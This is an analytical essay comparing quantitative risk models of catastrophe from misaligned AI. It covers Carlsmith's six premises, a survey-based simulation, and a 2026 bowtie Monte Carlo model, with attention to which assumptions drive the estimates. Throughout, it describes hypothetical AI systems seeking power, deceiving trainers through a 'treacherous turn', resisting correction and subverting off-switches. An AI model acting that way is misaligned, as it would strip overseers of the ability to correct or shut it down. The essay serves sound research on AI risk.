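# Which assumptions drive quantitative models of catastrophe from misaligned AI

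## The models and how their assumptions are tested

A quantitative model of catastrophe from misaligned AI breaks a possible disaster into steps or routes and assigns a probability to each. In this literature, an AI system is misaligned when it competently pursues objectives that the people who built or use it did not intend. The catastrophe is usually the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without human extinction. A small number of researchers and independent writers have built such models since the mid-2010s, and their overall probabilities differ considerably. Several of them also tested which assumption changes the overall probability most, and they reached conflicting answers. A model's dominant driver is the assumption that has the largest effect in such a test, under a stated measure and stated ranges.

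*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of building these models into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The first can be done without the second. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) diagrams the main routes by which an AI far more intelligent than people could seize control from humanity, but the diagram becomes a quantitative model only once somebody supplies values for its parameters.

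Supplying the values is the hard part, because there is no record of AI catastrophes like the failure records for pumps and valves that an engineer uses to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Touzet and colleagues add that developers lack a blueprint of how current systems work inside, since a training process fits the systems to data and nobody designs them part by part. The inputs are therefore mostly opinions, some more careful than others. So a finding that one assumption dominates is about the model and the opinions that went into it, and only indirectly about AI.

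### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents a model that several later authors borrowed or disputed. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He worries that capable AI agents with the wrong objectives would seek power over humans, because power helps with almost any objective, and would resist attempts to take it back. His forecast covers only the years before 2070.

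The systems that concern him have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument then runs through six premises, each with a probability:

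1. Timelines, 65%. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. This is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by investigations at Open Philanthropy, and he invited readers to put in theirs instead.
2. Incentives, 80%. People have strong reasons to build such systems. The remaining 20% mostly covers the chance that planning and strategic awareness turn out to be less useful than they look, because collections of specialised tools do the work.
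3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they actually meet, than to build ones that would but that still look attractive enough to deploy. The comparison matters. Alignment could be hard in absolute terms and the premise still false, if testing exposes bad systems and nobody wants them.
4. Power-seeking failures, 65%. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first, so this premise also requires that people respond to them badly.
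5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He put a trillion dollars of damage at roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, a long way short of losing the planet.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. That loss of power counts as an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith said he had not thought about this one very much.

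Every probability after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The 40% for alignment difficulty, for example, is the chance that alignment is hard in a world where APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. It is not a free-standing forecast. With conditional probabilities the chance that all six premises hold is simply their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

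0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The running total is 52% after the incentives premise, 21% after alignment difficulty, 13.5% after power-seeking failures and 5.4% after disempowerment. The last premise lowers it only slightly, to about 5%. This kind of model is called a premise-decomposition model because it splits catastrophe into conditional steps and multiplies their probabilities. It is also conjunctive, meaning that several things must all go wrong for catastrophe to occur.

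### A range of 1% to 40%

Carlsmith tested the sensitivity of his estimate by putting in low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises, and the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reported this range in a footnote without the values he used, but a range this wide doesn't require an extreme probability for any premise. Lowering each probability by about a quarter, so that 65% becomes 49% and 40% becomes 30%, reduces the product to about 1%. Six probabilities of about 86% each give a product of about 40%.

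His central estimate also varied, between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He gave this as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers, and added that the variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying. The test shows how unstable the total is, but it can't be used to rank the premises, because he reported only the low and high ends for the whole product and not the effect of each premise alone.

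In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% but left the six original inputs unchanged. Two months earlier, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he had told a student audience that he was more worried than before, "especially for premises two through five", but had not really pinned down his current estimates. When he later announced a shorter version of the report, he again wrote "greater than 10%". Because none of these sources gives revised probabilities for the premises, readers can trace only the original 5% back to specific inputs.

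Readers can't tell from a doubled product which assumptions drove the change, because many different revisions could produce it. Raising each of the four premises he mentioned by 18% of its value would roughly double the product, with incentives going from 80% to about 94% and alignment difficulty from 40% to 47%. Raising alignment difficulty alone from 40% to 78% would have the same effect. The first revision would mean becoming a little more pessimistic about all four premises, while the second would mean changing one's mind about a single technical problem.

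### Doubt about numbers and doubt about structure

Carlsmith was doing a sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the output changes. Doubt about the inputs, such as whether to put alignment difficulty at 40% or 60%, is called parameter uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps, links and outcomes belong in the model.

Carlsmith acknowledged his structural assumptions. His conclusion could be true even if some of his premises were false. People might deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. The product of his probabilities, taking them as given, is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. He suggested adding perhaps a percentage point or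 two for the missing scenarios, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled".

Unlike a model with a single chain, a disjunctive model has several routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Adjusting the probabilities within one route would not reveal that a model had left out the other two. Doubts of this sort led the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) to map the disputes about AI risk before it built a quantitative model.

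The number of steps can also distort the estimate. Carlsmith himself worried that a forecaster who is reluctant to call anything very likely will get a lower answer from a longer list of premises. Someone who never goes above 80% can reach at most 26% with six premises and 11% with ten. But he added that a shorter list can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also thought people might fail to update fully on the earlier premises when they judge the later ones, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

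For parameter uncertainty, two techniques do most of the work in the models that follow.

A one-at-a-time test moves one input, or one group of related inputs, from a low value to a high value while everything else stays fixed. The analyst records how much the output changes, repeats this for each input, and ranks the inputs by the size of the change. The test is easy to run and interpret, but it does not account for inputs that may move together, and the ranking can depend on the values at which the other inputs are fixed.

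A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a distribution of possible values, and a computer draws one value from each and calculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times produces a spread of results instead of a single number. To find which input drives the risk, the analyst can compare high-risk runs with low-risk runs and look for the input that differs most between them. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) combines both techniques with a bowtie model, a diagram that traces threats through preventive barriers to one central event (here the loss of human control), then through mitigating barriers to its consequences.

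Carlsmith also tried sampling, in a rough model built with Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws inputs from ranges. This narrowed his 1% to 40% range a bit, because independent draws for six premises rarely all land near the same extreme. If each premise has a one-in-ten chance of landing near its low end, all six land there together once in a million runs. But independence is an assumption, and Carlsmith warned that his sampling missed some kinds of correlation. A person who is pessimistic about alignment may well be pessimistic about containment for the same reasons, which would make the extremes much more common.

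### Why a product does not rank its own premises

Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of six premises, so the same proportional change to any one of them has the same effect on the result. Halving the probability of the timelines premise, or of any other, lowers the result from 5.1% to 2.6%. This holds even for the last premise, which hardly anybody disputes, and it would hold whatever probabilities Carlsmith had chosen. Ranking the premises by importance therefore requires an estimate of how far each probability could plausibly change.

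Ranges break the tie. If a premise has a central value p and runs from a low value to a high one while the rest stay fixed, the swing in the result is:

swing = P × (high − low) / p

How the assumptions rank as drivers of the total depends largely on the ranges the analyst chooses. If, to use invented ranges, alignment difficulty could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the total runs from 2.6% to 7.7%. If incentives could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, it runs only from 4.5% to 5.8%. Alignment difficulty looks like the dominant driver, but only because it was given the wider range relative to its central value. An analyst who was confident about alignment but unsure whether anyone will want agents could reverse the order without changing the formula or the central estimates.

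One test seems to avoid the choice of ranges. Set each premise to certainty in turn, leave the other five at Carlsmith's values, and see how far the risk rises:

| Premise | 2021 input | Risk by 2070 if the premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking failures | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
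| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment lower Carlsmith's estimate more than any other assumptions do. A reader who is certain that alignment will be hard, or that people could never contain a system once it had caused a trillion dollars of damage, would multiply the estimate by 2.5. Being certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 would raise it only to 7.9%.

This table is less informative than it seems. Setting a premise to certainty divides the product by that premise's probability, so the ranking is just the list of inputs sorted from lowest to highest. The premises differ only when they are raised, since setting any of the six to zero makes the risk zero and they all tie again. Using certainty as the upper limit is also a choice, and it lets alignment difficulty rise by 60 percentage points but the last premise by only five.

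The tie for the largest effect also disappears when the number of steps changes. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises: 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty (with incentives folded in), and 20% for deployed systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is about 4.6%, close to the original. Setting one premise at a time to certainty raises it to 7% for timelines, 13% for alignment difficulty, and nearly 23% for the final premise. The final premise now has the largest effect because it combines three sources of doubt that the original argument treated separately.

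The wording of the premises has a similar effect. The same appendix has a version that describes things going well, with a 60% chance that alignment is not much harder and a 20% chance that strong incentives are absent. Halving the 60% raises the risk of catastrophe from 5.1% to 9.0%, while halving the 20% raises it only to 5.8%. A proportional test therefore distinguishes between the premises in this version, although it could not when they described failure.

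Looking for drivers can still be useful, but nobody can check a claim such as "containment matters most" without knowing the ranges, measure and model behind it. The ranges can come from one author's judgment of what is plausible, from published estimates or from a survey. People who have assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises disagree enough that the choice of source matters.

### Four answers

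The published tests support four different answers about what matters most. One analysis of survey answers found that correctability, meaning whether people can stop, contain or reverse a misaligned system after it starts to act, best separates low-risk forecasts from high-risk ones. A second view is that catastrophe depends mainly on alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to build capable systems that do not seek power. A third emphasizes timing and deployment pressure, meaning when dangerous systems arrive and how strongly their developers feel pushed to use them before they are safe. A fourth is that the model's structure should be considered before its numbers, since adding a route to catastrophe or changing the order of events can change the total as much as a new estimate would.

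| Model | Year | Type | Source of inputs | Reported driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Premise-decomposition | Author's judgement | None; a range for the total only |
| Simulation on Carlsmith's steps | 2022 | Monte Carlo, drawing each premise from a random respondent | Survey of people who follow AI risk | Whether power-seeking scales to disempowerment |
| Model with alignment and catastrophe in either order | 2022 | Structural variant | Judgement | The order of events |
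| Model of linked propositions | 2022 | Conditional probabilities | Existing expert estimates | Time horizon: higher risk by 2100 than by 2070 |
| *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* | 2026 | Bowtie with Monte Carlo | Ranges from published estimates | Starting likelihood of the threats; among the barriers tested, alignment techniques |

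## The view that correctability matters most

In Carlsmith's model, correctability matters at the fifth premise, the step from serious damage to permanent disempowerment. The argument for treating this step as decisive is that correction limits the harm from every earlier mistake. Developers might fail to align a system for reasons nobody foresaw, and competition might push them into releasing it anyway. If people can still shut the system down, contain it or undo what it has done, they can try again after even a dreadful accident, but the mistake becomes permanent once they lose that ability.

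A plain product of premises does not express this argument, because every premise in it is equally necessary. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give loss of control a more prominent place. Their model concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. It has four probabilities: that such AI arrives within a given period (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions so that humans can no longer interfere (p₂), that its goals are misaligned when it does so (p₃), and that a system with good goals at the start can't correct them if they later turn out badly (p₄). The risk of catastrophe is then:

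P = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Without a takeover, the risk in this model is zero however badly aligned the AI is. Good alignment at the start gives no such guarantee. With all four probabilities at 50%, the risk is about 19%. Halving the chance of takeover lowers it to 9%, while halving the chance of misalignment lowers it only to 16%, and removing initial misalignment altogether still leaves 12.5%. (Halving the chance that the technology arrives at all would do as much as halving the chance of takeover.)

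This support comes from the form of a formula. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for their four probabilities and filled them in with illustrative values. They are also not optimistic that people will keep the ability to correct AI. They expect firms that keep slow human decision-makers in the loop to lose out to firms that don't, so people may give up that ability without any AI system having to seize it.

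### Forty-two respondents and 5,000 forecasts

Most of the evidence about what people believe comes from a survey and simulation that Alex Bates reported in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, entered the essay for an AI forecasting prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy later awarded it a $25,000 third prize in its own contest, but said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

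Bates recruited 42 people through a blog and two online forums where AI risk is a regular topic. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts, either fully or marginally. The questions followed Carlsmith's structure with two changes. Respondents had to assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, so the timelines premise disappeared. A new question split off cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, since the prize asked about AI that is out of control. The average answers were:

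| Step, given all the steps before it | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophic actions | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
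| Its power scales until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates thought the 18.7% was misleading because it ignores how widely the answers varied. To account for that variation, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of aliens. The method, mixed-respondent sampling, takes the answer on incentives from one randomly chosen respondent, the answer on alignment from another, and so on through the six steps, then multiplies them. Bates used it to produce 5,000 simulated forecasts. Several readers disputed its assumption that a person's answers to different steps are unrelated.

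The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%. Bates preferred to report the geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back to a probability. Very low forecasts lower this average a lot. For two forecasts of 50% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 3%.

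About half of the simulated forecasts fell below 3%, and about 5% of them were at 50% or higher. The forecasts cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the result.

### Which answers separate low risk from high

To find out what drove the differences, Bates compared simulated worlds with a risk below 3% ("safe") to those with a risk above 35% ("dangerous"). Roughly 2,500 of the 5,000 worlds were safe and fewer than 400 were dangerous. The comparison left out the remaining two-fifths.

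For each of the six questions, Bates then drew one curve of the answers the computer had picked in the safe worlds and another of those it had picked in the dangerous worlds. Settling a question would tell people a lot about which kind of world they live in if its two curves are far apart, and almost nothing if they coincide.

The two curves for incentives nearly coincided. On alignment difficulty, the safe worlds had a large group of low answers that was missing from the dangerous ones, so confidence that the probability is 20% or less would point strongly towards a safe world. Bates judged that two other questions had the highest value of information, meaning that learning their answers would be expected to change the forecast most. One is whether the chance that nobody deliberately tasks AI with ending humanity is below about 60%. The other is whether the chance that power-seeking scales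 to disempowerment is below about 50%.

The question about deliberate tasking strangely ranks near the top. A low answer means that people probably will order an AI to wipe out humanity, yet the model counts such a world as safe because the AI did as it was told. Bates therefore set this question aside and concluded that people would learn more by asking about containment than about any other single step. Bates added that if humanity has about a 60% or better chance of containing a hostile AI, the world is very likely safe.

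That last claim does not fit well with the survey's averages. A 60% chance of containment leaves a 40% chance of disempowerment. Combined with the average answers to the other five questions, this gives a risk of 13%, more than four times the 3% limit for a safe world. Getting below that limit through containment alone would require a chance of containment above 90%. The claim may still hold for the simulated worlds as a group, where many of the low answers on scaling were much lower than 40% and low answers to other questions also reduced the risk.

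The cut-off for danger also affects what the test can find. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a world counts as dangerous only if all six answers are above 35%. Any question that many respondents answered with a figure below 35% will therefore separate the two groups, whatever it is about. The question about incentives was unlikely to separate them, because its answers averaged 97%. The test is good at finding where respondents disagree, but it would not reveal whether nearly all of them were overconfident about incentives. It also could not identify timing as important, because every respondent had to assume that AGI exists (Bates modelled timing separately in 2023).

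Bates compared the curves by eye and gave no figure for how far apart they were. He warns that the graphs are "horrifically easy to misinterpret", partly because safe worlds heavily outnumber dangerous ones. A proper judgement has to use Bayes' rule to combine the shape of the curves with those starting proportions. The published ranking is therefore rough. It puts containment well ahead of incentives, but containment's lead over alignment difficulty is less certain.

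### Experts and non-experts

The table of answers also supports this view. Experts put the chance of failing to contain a misaligned AI at about three in four, and non-experts at about one in two. The two groups' answers to the other questions were much closer. Bates concluded that views about containment accounted for almost all of the difference between their estimates of overall risk.

The figures support a weaker version of this view: containment is by far the largest source of the gap between the whole sample's risk estimate and the experts', but it leaves much of the gap unexplained. If the whole sample adopted the experts' 75.9% on scaling and kept its other answers, its risk would rise from 18.7% to 24.9%, closing a little under 60% of the gap with the experts' 29.6%. Adopting the experts' answer on deliberate tasking would raise the risk to 20.7%, and no other single answer would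 raise it above 20%.

The first column also includes the 14 experts, so it understates how far apart the two groups were. Bates averaged the answers by the geometric mean of odds, so the non-experts' averages can be calculated from the published ones. If everybody answered every question, the 28 non-experts averaged about 46% on scaling and about 71% on alignment difficulty. So the less worried group already believed that alignment would be hard. Bates compared their outlook to the common attitude towards virus research that governments will do it, somebody will eventually release something terrible, and somebody else will then probably come up with a vaccine.

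This suggests that worried people differ from relaxed ones mainly in their beliefs about containment, but expert knowledge may not explain the difference. Bates suspected a selection effect, since people who find AI frightening are most likely to put in the time to become experts on it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a more recent survey, found a similar division among 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. On the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Safety researchers and academics differed more on this statement (by 1.64) than on whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.32), whether existing methods can produce it (1.17) or whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation (0.36).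 The only statement that divided them more was that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is closer to a conclusion about the danger than a reason for it.

Field also found that 15% of respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the idea. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but the sample can't establish that because only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship programme. Respondents also rated their agreement instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate from the survey how much of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from different views on the off switch.

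### Problems with the survey and its checks

Bates is inconsistent about which question matters most. The analysis singles out containment, but in the conclusion Bates ranks alignment first and calls the chance that it proves easy the "best early differentiator" between safe and dangerous worlds. The essay exists in two versions. Both rank alignment first in the conclusion, but the summary names alignment in one and containment in the other. Most likely, Bates revised the summary and overlooked the conclusion, but the essay gives no measure of how well each question separated the worlds, so readers can't determine the ranking for themselves.

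The question about scaling was also hard to interpret. Under the survey invitation, Froolow (2022), *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, a respondent named Thomas Kwa objected to the question's wording. Kwa had answered 70%, but put the chance that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would disempower humanity at more than 80%. The answer was lower because the first AGI might be too weak to take over, while other systems could become strong enough days or years later. A respondent could therefore be pessimistic about containment in general and still give a moderate answer. Bates acknowledged a related flaw in the model, which includes only one AGI, and containing that one would be little evidence that the next could be contained.

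Bates also changed Carlsmith's fourth premise. Carlsmith asked whether deployed systems would seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Bates asked respondents whether AGI would encounter inputs that gave it the power to do a lot of damage, which is easier to accept. Respondents who doubted that it would use this power could only express that doubt at the next step, scaling. A low figure for scaling might therefore reflect a belief about correctability, that human countermeasures would work, or it might only reflect doubt that the AI would try to do damage.

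Other flaws are less specific to containment. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, which weakens any comparison between the two leading candidates. Only some assumed that no other catastrophe would come first, and Bates thought this inconsistency made the answers slightly too high on average. Bates also had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because the original answers can't be converted into usable odds.

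Several checks tested whether the simulation's forecasts would still bunch at the low end. When the simulation used only the experts' answers, the share of worlds below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%. The share was similar when the probabilities given by Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report replaced the survey. For that version, Bates multiplied their odds by 1.5 and treated the arrival of AGI as certain, calling the adjustment completely ad hoc. A shorter model, which merged steps that might be redundant and left four, produced fewer extremely low forecasts, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed.

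These results suggest that the bunching does not depend on one group of respondents or on having exactly six steps. They don't show which step matters most, because Bates did not report a new comparison of safe and dangerous worlds for any of them.

After a reader asked about extreme answers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question and reran the simulation. This is the closest thing to a second test of the ranking. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers had produced much of the headline result. Containment was the only step where answers still varied by a factor of ten or more. This is better evidence for containment's place in the ranking than the checks in the essay, because it shows that the disagreement about containment did not come from a handful of outliers.

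### Bostrom and Goertzel

An earlier study points the other way. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, took two writers who had thought about the subject for years, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, and translated their published arguments into inputs for a risk model. They used a simplified form of the diagram in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, with six conditions that must all hold. They set three of these to certainty, because the dispute did not concern them, and chose values for the rest:

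| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Goertzel's risk with Bostrom's value for this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 22.5% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Total risk | 51% | 10% | |

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree least about containment. Most of the fivefold difference in their totals comes from their disagreement about the AI's goals, and the largest single part comes from whether humans can instil safe ones. Bostrom thinks human values are so complicated that developers may fail even when they try hard. Goertzel thinks these values are harder to learn than most other concepts, but not extraordinarily so. Bostrom also expects a superintelligent AI to protect whatever goals it started with, while Goertzel thinks it might drift towards values that nearly all such minds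 would share.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about containment because they disagree about whether an AI could hide its intentions. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel replies that an AI of middling intelligence would be a poor liar and would show its bad values before it learned to conceal them, giving people time to reprogram it or shut it down. Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's view 90% of the weight, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were nowhere near able to sustain a complex deception. They estimated the total risk at about 25%, and giving Bostrom's view all the weight on this point would have raised that only to about 30%.

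This is weak evidence against the correctability view. Baum and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, without getting them from Bostrom or Goertzel. The numbers were mainly for illustration, and Baum and colleagues warned that many could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They deliberately kept the difference on containment small because Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute covered only one part of containment. Containment also depends on how fast an AI improves itself and on the barriers around a system that is already superintelligent, and the two writers may disagree about those too.

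Ranking containment against alignment is also difficult because, as the study discusses, confining an AI could affect both. Cutting an AI off from the outside world should make it easier to contain, but might also deprive it of the contact with people from which it could learn human values, and so make its goals less safe. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation, while Goertzel has argued that an open project would be safer. In the study's model, a measure that reduced the chance of containment failure by a fifth would lower the total risk only if it raised the chance of unsafe goals by less than a quarter. Baum and colleagues did not try to estimate the size of either effect.

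## The view that alignment difficulty matters most

The simplest argument for putting alignment difficulty first is that developers need containment, off-switches and emergency plans only if an AI system's objectives differ from their own.

The second part of the argument is that people can correct a system only after they notice something is wrong with it, and some kinds of misalignment would be hard to notice. For example, a deceptively aligned system behaves well in training so that developers leave its goals alone, then turns against them later, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". If training often produced such systems, people might have a working off-switch and see no reason to use it. So on this view the risk depends mostly on whether dangerous misalignment arises and survives training.

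*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026, contains the most detailed test relevant to this view. It estimates the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, and among the barriers it tested, alignment techniques had the largest effect. Redoing the calculation from the published inputs shows that this ranking depends heavily on which inputs the test grouped together.

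### Six routes to losing control

The preventive half of the bowtie contains six threats. Each has a starting likelihood, which is the chance that the threat arises before any barrier acts, and two or three barriers that may fail. Multiplying the starting likelihood by the failure probabilities of its barriers gives the risk from that route, and the total is the sum over all six:

P(loss of control) = Σ (starting likelihood × product of barrier failure probabilities)

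For deceptive alignment this is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 2.7%. The central inputs for all six routes are:

| Threat | Starting likelihood (range) | Barriers, with the chance that each fails | Risk from this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% (10–20%) | Containment 60%, compute controls 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% (12–25%) | Testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, compute controls 40% | 2.0% |
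| Deceptive alignment | 20% (15–30%) | Corrigibility training 60%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
| Irreversible lock-in of bad values | 12% (8–18%) | Oversight and value updates 55%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switches | 14% (10–20%) | Hardware failsafes 65%, redundant kill switches 60%, compute controls 40% | 2.2% |
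| Malicious misuse | 10% (5–15%) | Access control and licensing 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Corrigibility training means training a system to accept correction, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside it. Compute controls limit the hardware available for building large models.

The probabilities of the six routes add up to 12.4% before rounding. Adding them assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive. If the threats were independent, the total would be about 11.8%, so the assumption makes little difference.

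The simulation gave every input a triangular distribution, which peaks at the central value and falls to zero at the low and high ends. In each of 1,000 runs, it drew all the inputs independently. The median risk was 12.8%, slightly above the sum in the table because several ranges extend further above the central value than below it. Ninety percent of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%, an interval that is narrow largely because the draws were independent.

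### Which inputs moved the total

The preprint reports a test that varied one group of inputs at a time. Moving all six starting likelihoods to the ends of their ranges changed the risk from 12.8% to 8.2% and 17.9%. Doing the same with the alignment techniques gave about 11.5% and 14.1%. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each changed the risk by 5 to 6% of its original value in either direction, and access control changed it by about 4%.

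The likelihood that threats arise ranks first, and the techniques for preventing misalignment rank second. Both results seem to support the alignment view, but they may partly reflect how many routes each group appears in. The starting likelihoods enter all six routes, the alignment techniques three, governance two, and shutdown mechanisms and access control one each. A group that appears in more routes can affect more of the total, so a barrier can rank low just because the diagram uses it once.

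Compute controls also appear in three routes, and the preprint didn't vary them. It tested only what it called "barriers of interest". Running the same calculation on some of the omitted groups, with the published ranges, gives a different picture:

| Inputs moved together | Change in the risk, relative to its central value | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All six starting likelihoods | −36% to +40% | Reported |
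| Alignment techniques | −10.5% to +10.5% | Reported |
| International governance | 5–6% either way | Reported |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 5–6% either way | Reported |
| Access control | About 4% either way | Reported |
| Compute controls | About −11.5% to +11.5% | Calculated from published inputs |
| Alignment techniques, corrigibility training, and interpretability and monitoring | About −18% to +24% | Calculated from published inputs |
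| Compute controls, international governance and access control | About −21% to +24% | Calculated from published inputs |
| All preventive barriers | About −47% to +68% | Calculated from published inputs |

Compute controls rank slightly ahead of alignment techniques. The two groups act on almost the same share of the risk, and both have ranges of ten percentage points either way, but compute controls have a lower central value, so the same ten points count for slightly more. The difference in importance is very small, but it is enough to keep alignment techniques out of second place.

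On these inputs, the technical and political barriers are about equally important, but either can look dominant if an analyst splits the other into separate factors. A supporter of the alignment view could fairly object that "alignment techniques" is too narrow a label, since corrigibility training and interpretability are also meant to prevent or catch misalignment. Grouping the three together more than doubles the upward swing. Grouping compute controls, governance and licensing in the same way produces a swing just as large.

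The starting likelihoods' top ranking has the same weakness, because they were the only inputs that the preprint varied as a complete set. Varying all the preventive barriers together takes the risk from about 7% to about 21%, a wider range than the starting likelihoods produce.

### Whether "how likely threats are" explains anything

Halving all six starting likelihoods halves the total risk of losing control, whatever the barriers are, because every route begins with one of those likelihoods. We therefore learn very little from the finding that this risk depends on how likely the threats are, which is nearly circular.

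Some of the inputs add to the circularity. To justify the 18% starting likelihood for power-seeking, the preprint cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median 5% chance of human extinction. That figure is already an estimate of overall risk, so it reflects whatever the respondents believed about safeguards. The preprint then adjusts it and multiplies it by its own estimates of how likely safeguards are to fail. It also uses Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty to support both the 20% starting likelihood of deceptive alignment and the 45% chance that alignment techniques fail.

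The test would have explained more if it had moved one threat at a time rather than the whole group. With the published inputs, malicious misuse produces the largest swing of any single threat. Raising its starting likelihood from 5% to 15% changes the total by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for deceptive alignment and between 1.1 and 1.6 for each of the others. Misuse here means weaponising aligned AI, so better alignment would not remove this threat, yet it accounts for a quarter of the swing that seemed to support the alignment view.

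Misuse also has the lowest starting likelihood of the six threats. It contributes as much as it does because it has two barriers in the diagram, while the other threats have three. A third barrier with a 50% chance of failure would halve its contribution.

Two more threats fit the alignment view only partly. Subverted off-switches are at least as much a failure of correctability as of alignment, and the preprint defines value lock-in partly as a loss of corrigibility. Deceptive alignment fits the view best and is the largest single route, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the total.

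*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a framework for analysing how AI might cause a civilisational catastrophe, does not rank assumptions. It leaves that to models of particular pathways, once there are data to constrain them. The bowtie model describes particular pathways, but many of its barrier estimates are marked as inferred in the preprint, with no direct figure in the cited source.

### After control is lost

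The sensitivity test covers only the preventive half of the bowtie. It leaves out the barriers that act after people lose control, so it can't compare alignment with correctability in the full sense.

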